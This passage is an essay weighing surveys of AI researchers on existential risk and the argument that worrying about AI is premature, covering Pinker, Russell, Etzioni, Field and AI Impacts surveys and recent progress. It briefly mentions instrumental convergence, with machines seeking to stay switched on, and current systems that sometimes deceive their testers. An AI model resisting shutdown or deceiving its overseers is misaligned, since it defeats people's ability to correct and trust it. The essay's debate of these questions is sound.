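Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are not known to have any special skill at forecasting. These doubts matter to a reader deciding whether to be reassured or alarmed, but not to one who only wants to learn what researchers believe. They weaken Pinker's appeal to experts as much as they weaken his critics' use of surveys.

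Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well AI researchers know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS), and 111 responded. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. This is the idea that machines with quite different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, and it is central to the case for worry. A third of respondents knew no more than the name of the "alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want.

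In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so a single word like "worried" describes AI researchers poorly.

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation with familiarity with the alignment problem was weaker still. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who were better informed and far more concerned than the rest. Field had recruited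 most of them through a safety fellowship.

Field also had respondents read a short text, and the results give little support to the idea that sceptics merely haven't heard the arguments. Some got Russell's Edge essay, some got one of two other warnings about technology, and some got an ordinary news article that didn't mention AGI. Russell's essay was the best received of the four, but none of them changed people's opinions by much. The test was limited, since each respondent read only one short passage and only 87 people got past it to the final part of the survey. Still, if most of the sceptics had never heard the case for worry, Russell's essay would probably have persuaded more of them.

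## Is it too early to worry?

Researchers who give catastrophe a real chance may still think it too early to do anything about it. Pinker has argued since 2015 that worrying now is a mistake, and so have several AI researchers. Written out, the premature-worry argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that could cause an existential catastrophe is a long way off.
2. People can't do much useful work on a danger that distant.
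3. Worrying about it has costs.
4. Therefore, paying attention to it now is wasteful or harmful.

Nobody has to think AI harmless to accept this, which is part of its appeal.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, a short essay for Edge, Pinker (2015) called the current fears "a waste of emotional energy" and the scenario "closer to the Y2K bug than the Manhattan Project". Mocking the forecasts, he wrote that we have "a long time to plan for this" because human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been". He doubted that anyone would ever have a strong enough economic motive to build a machine that matched the whole human mind. In 2018 he added, in Popular Science, that he knew of no projects to build an AGI. Andrew Ng made the best-known version of the argument when he compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

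Pinker's 2015 version doesn't fit the second premise very well, because having a long time to plan helps only if people use it to plan. The Y2K bug is an awkward example for the same reason, since programmers met a known deadline because they started the repairs before it arrived.

He gave a better version in the 2020 conversation with Russell that the Future of Life Institute published. He said that people who try to see further ahead than they can reasonably predict end up afraid of the wrong things. His example was that people in the 1970s worried about running out of petroleum, whereas the problem now is having too much of it. He thought the institutes studying AI risk were "misallocating our worry budget", and that clever people would do more good working on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or Alzheimer's disease.

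### Etzioni's survey

In March 2016, the AAAI sent 193 of its fellows, who are senior figures in the field, a one-question survey on behalf of Oren Etzioni. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

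Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review in September. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him put 74 of the 80 fellows on the same side. The article's headline was "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", and according to its subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believed in such a threat. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be Etzioni's, and the magazine has also used a milder headline. But some readers accepted the headline's claim. *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017) cited the article to support the claim that most mainstream AI researchers think the "doomsday concerns" are unfounded.

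Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out in their reply that Etzioni had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence, not whether they considered it a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so the headline's evidence that experts weren't worried included an answer from one of the field's most prominent worriers. Bostrom, too, thought the dates in his own surveys were probably too early. Dafoe and Russell suggested that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That also overstates the result, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable, but it is closer to what the fellows were asked.

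When people expect AI to arrive doesn't show how dangerous they think it will be. They may expect it soon and think it will be safe, or expect it late and still fear it. Slate Star Codex reports that earlier research found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it risky.

Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and wrote that the two sides differed on many details, "but time will tell". He said his main point had been that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which his article had supplied. He didn't address the objection that the data were about something else.

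His survey is still decent evidence that the first premise held in 2016. The response rate was respectable, the respondents were eminent, and none of them expected superintelligence within ten years. Dafoe and Russell accepted the figures and said they were consistent with Bostrom's. But the headline went straight from the first premise to a claim even stronger than the conclusion, with no argument in between.

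### How long preparation takes

Replying to Ng in 2019, Russell wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act. The right time to start depends on how long the preparations will take as well as on when the danger arrives. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made a similar argument. It predicted that high-level machine intelligence would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that research should begin anyway because making such machines safe would take several decades of research and coordination.

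Russell also thought that Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars was misleading. Worrying about overpopulation there sounds silly partly because nobody is trying to send billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were already spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

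The asteroid example favors Russell's argument a little too much, because the date is known and disaster is certain. With AI, people have at best a range of possible dates. But the argument doesn't need a known date, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose preparing for dangerous AI takes 20 years, and the chances of its arrival are those in the table.

| When dangerous AI arrives | Invented chance | Ready if work starts now? | Ready if work starts in 10 years? |
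|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | No | No |
| In 10 to 20 years | 10% | No | No |
| In 20 to 30 years | 15% | Yes | No |
| Later, or never | 70% | Yes | Yes |

If work starts now, the chance that the AI arrives before people are ready is 5% + 10% = 15%. If it starts in ten years, the chance is 5% + 10% + 15% = 30%. The delay therefore adds 15 percentage points, even though the chance that the AI arrives during the delay itself is only 5%. In general, if preparation takes T years, people wait D years before starting, and F(t) is the chance that the AI arrives within t years, the delay adds F(T + D) − F(T) to the chance of being unready.

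The years that matter most in this example are 20 to 30 years ahead, which most people would call the distant future. Someone can be right that nothing alarming will happen in the next decade and still be wrong to wait until it is over. Etzioni's survey helps little here, because a fellow who chose "more than 25 years" could have meant 26 years or 200.

AI could arrive before people are ready for it without causing a catastrophe. If one such arrival in ten did cause one, the delay would add 1.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and people could then compare that with what they would gain by spending the decade on something else.

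The same arithmetic can also support waiting. If preparing took 20 years and people could be sure that dangerous AI was at least 30 years away, a ten-year delay would add no risk. It would also add none if, ten years from now, researchers understood the real machines well enough to finish the preparations in 10 years instead of 20, because they would be ready in year 20 either way. So Russell's asteroid argument defeats the claim that distance in time is enough reason to wait, but someone who accepts it can still hold the second premise, that early work is mostly useless.

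### The case for waiting

Many researchers seem to have held roughly this view in 2016. In their survey, Grace and colleagues showed respondents Russell's argument about badly chosen goals, then asked how valuable it was to work on the problem "today", compared with other problems in AI. Twenty-two percent said much less valuable, 41% said less valuable, 28% said as valuable, 7% said more valuable and 1.4% said much more valuable.

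Although 70% of respondents said the problem was at least moderately important, 63% thought work on it was less valuable than other work in the field. At least 33% must have given both answers. Slate Star Codex read them charitably, as people who thought the danger plausible but saw little point in working on it yet. Their answers are the best support for the argument that worry is premature, because they recognized the problem.

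AI Impacts summarised the same answers by pointing instead to the third of researchers who thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Both summaries are accurate. But the question compared this work only with other AI research, and a problem can rank below average in a busy field and still deserve much more effort than it gets. Nearly half the respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only about one in nine wanted it lower. That question, however, counted work on policy and on making present systems easier to understand as safety research, so respondents who wanted more of it did not necessarily want more work on extinction.

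A later article in the magazine Noema explains why early work might be useless. It favours forecasting AI in the near term, but argues that the unknowns then multiply so quickly that planning around more distant forecasts is impractical. This objection is serious because someone who had set out in 1990 to make AI safe might have spent years on hand-written rules, and little of that work would apply to a system that learns from data.

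Another question is whether people worried about AI should work on something else instead. In 2020 Pinker objected to an argument, common among people who study existential risk, that losing all future generations would be so bad that even a minuscule chance of it justifies almost any effort. He said the same argument would have us take precautions against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils". He is right that an argument is a bad guide to spending if it would justify spending any amount on anything imaginable. Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether that was wise. The case for working on AI safety also doesn't depend on minuscule probabilities. Surveyed researchers' estimates of the risk are unreliable, but they are around one in twenty.

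Alarm can also stigmatize a technology, which is why Pinker brought up nuclear power. He thinks it could have done much to solve climate change if other countries had built it as France did. By Russell's own figures, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year between 1991 and 2010 as it had just before the Chernobyl accident. If even half of that slowdown came from exaggerated fear, people who spread alarm about a useful technology can do great harm without meaning to.

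Some AI researchers used to worry that talk of existential risk would harm them or their field. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Yoshua Bengio, years before he came to worry about the risk himself, said that people in his field were worried about "the fear-mongering" rather than the danger. He thought it might put off investors and students, and that someone who believed in the danger might attack researchers.

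Some people neither dismiss the subject nor want to start work now, but would wait for signs that general AI is coming. Barack Obama took this position in 2016. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), he thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off but saw "some prudence" in thinking about which benchmarks would show it coming. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the danger.) Etzioni later proposed some signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test among them. Waiting for signs is a sensible way to save effort, provided that they appear early enough. If preparation takes 20 years and the last sign appears five years before the AI arrives, waiting for it will leave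 too little time to prepare.

### What has happened since

Pinker's remark about projects was already out of date when he published it. Seth Baum had counted 45 of them in 2017, the number Torres gave in reply, and DeepMind and OpenAI ran two of the largest. If Pinker meant only that nobody was building an omniscient machine, his remark gave readers no reason to think that AGI in the ordinary sense was far away. His earlier doubt about economic motives hasn't held up either. By 2020 he agreed that money was "pouring into AI" and objected only that it wasn't going into the kind of single-minded machine that the scare stories describe.

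Researchers' own expectations have changed too. The three AI Impacts surveys asked when machines would outdo people at every task. Respondents collectively gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and, as Grace and colleagues report, by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved one year earlier in six years, then thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

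The dates deserve little trust, because they depended heavily on how the question was worded. Other respondents to the 2023 survey were asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing as machines doing every task, and their even-odds date was 2116. Even on the question about tasks, people who were asked to name a year put an even chance 17 years away, while people who were asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. But even 34 years was less than the combined figure of 37 from the year before, and the date for automating every occupation had moved 48 years earlier. The surveys are therefore fairly good evidence that researchers changed their minds, but much weaker evidence of what year they expected.

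Müller and Bostrom had found even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, but they defined it less strictly, so their result doesn't show that the field once expected faster progress.

Some newer forecasts give much earlier dates. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes forecasters half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI says that these forecasters' views are fairly common within the AI safety community, so they are a poor guide to the whole field. But their forecasts for a year of progress on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, unlike some of the larger surveys' forecasts.

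Mathematics is the clearest case. Respondents in 2016 thought AI would take about 43 years to routinely prove theorems good enough for the top journals. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of those seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach until, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the AI did not work alone.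 The proof is still hard to reconcile with Pinker's 2015 claim that progress in AI is "hype-defyingly slow".

Fully self-driving cars, one of Etzioni's canaries, may also have arrived. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to a November 2026 report in Fortune. It is debatable whether they count as "fully" self-driving, because California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure.

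The best recent support for the first premise comes from the 2025 report of the AAAI's Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. In the panel's survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This fits Pinker's complaint in 2018 that recent advances came from faster chips and bigger data rather than a better understanding of intelligence. But the question didn't cover when AGI might arrive, so a researcher could agree that scaling won't be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years.

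Present systems still cannot do everything. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none of them met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. High-level machine intelligence, as the surveys define it, has not arrived, and nobody can rule out that the remaining work will take decades. But confidence that it will take that long has become hard to defend. The premature-worry argument depends on that confidence, because the mere possibility that dangerous AI is far away is no reason to put off preparing for it. Ng now sounds less certain than he did when he talked about Mars. In a later newsletter, *Existential risk I don't get it*, he was still sceptical, but he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" and was consulting people who took the risk seriously.

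The second premise is also somewhat weaker now. In 2015 it was reasonable to ask how anyone could make a machine safe without knowing what it would be like. Researchers can now experiment on systems that plan, write software and sometimes deceive the people testing them, and at least some of that work should carry over if AGI descends from these systems. The old objection still applies if AGI is quite different from them, as the AAAI's respondents might expect.

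The belief that AI was far off may never have been the main reason for the 2016 answers about the value of working on Russell's problem. By 2023 respondents expected AI much sooner, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but they still didn't generally think it more valuable to work on this problem than on others in AI. Most also rated it as harder than other problems. Perhaps they doubted that anyone would make much progress on it, or thought that other work was just as useful, and both reasons could still apply as AI got closer.

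None of this affects the third premise, which may even be stronger than when Pinker first used it, because the more useful AI becomes, the more people lose if fear keeps it from them. Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune also reported, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If a scare about superintelligence kept cars like these off the road, people would die in crashes that the cars would have avoided. But a few hundred researchers can study how to control a future AGI without keeping any driverless cars off the road, so the risk of losing these benefits is a much stronger argument against spreading panic than against doing the research.
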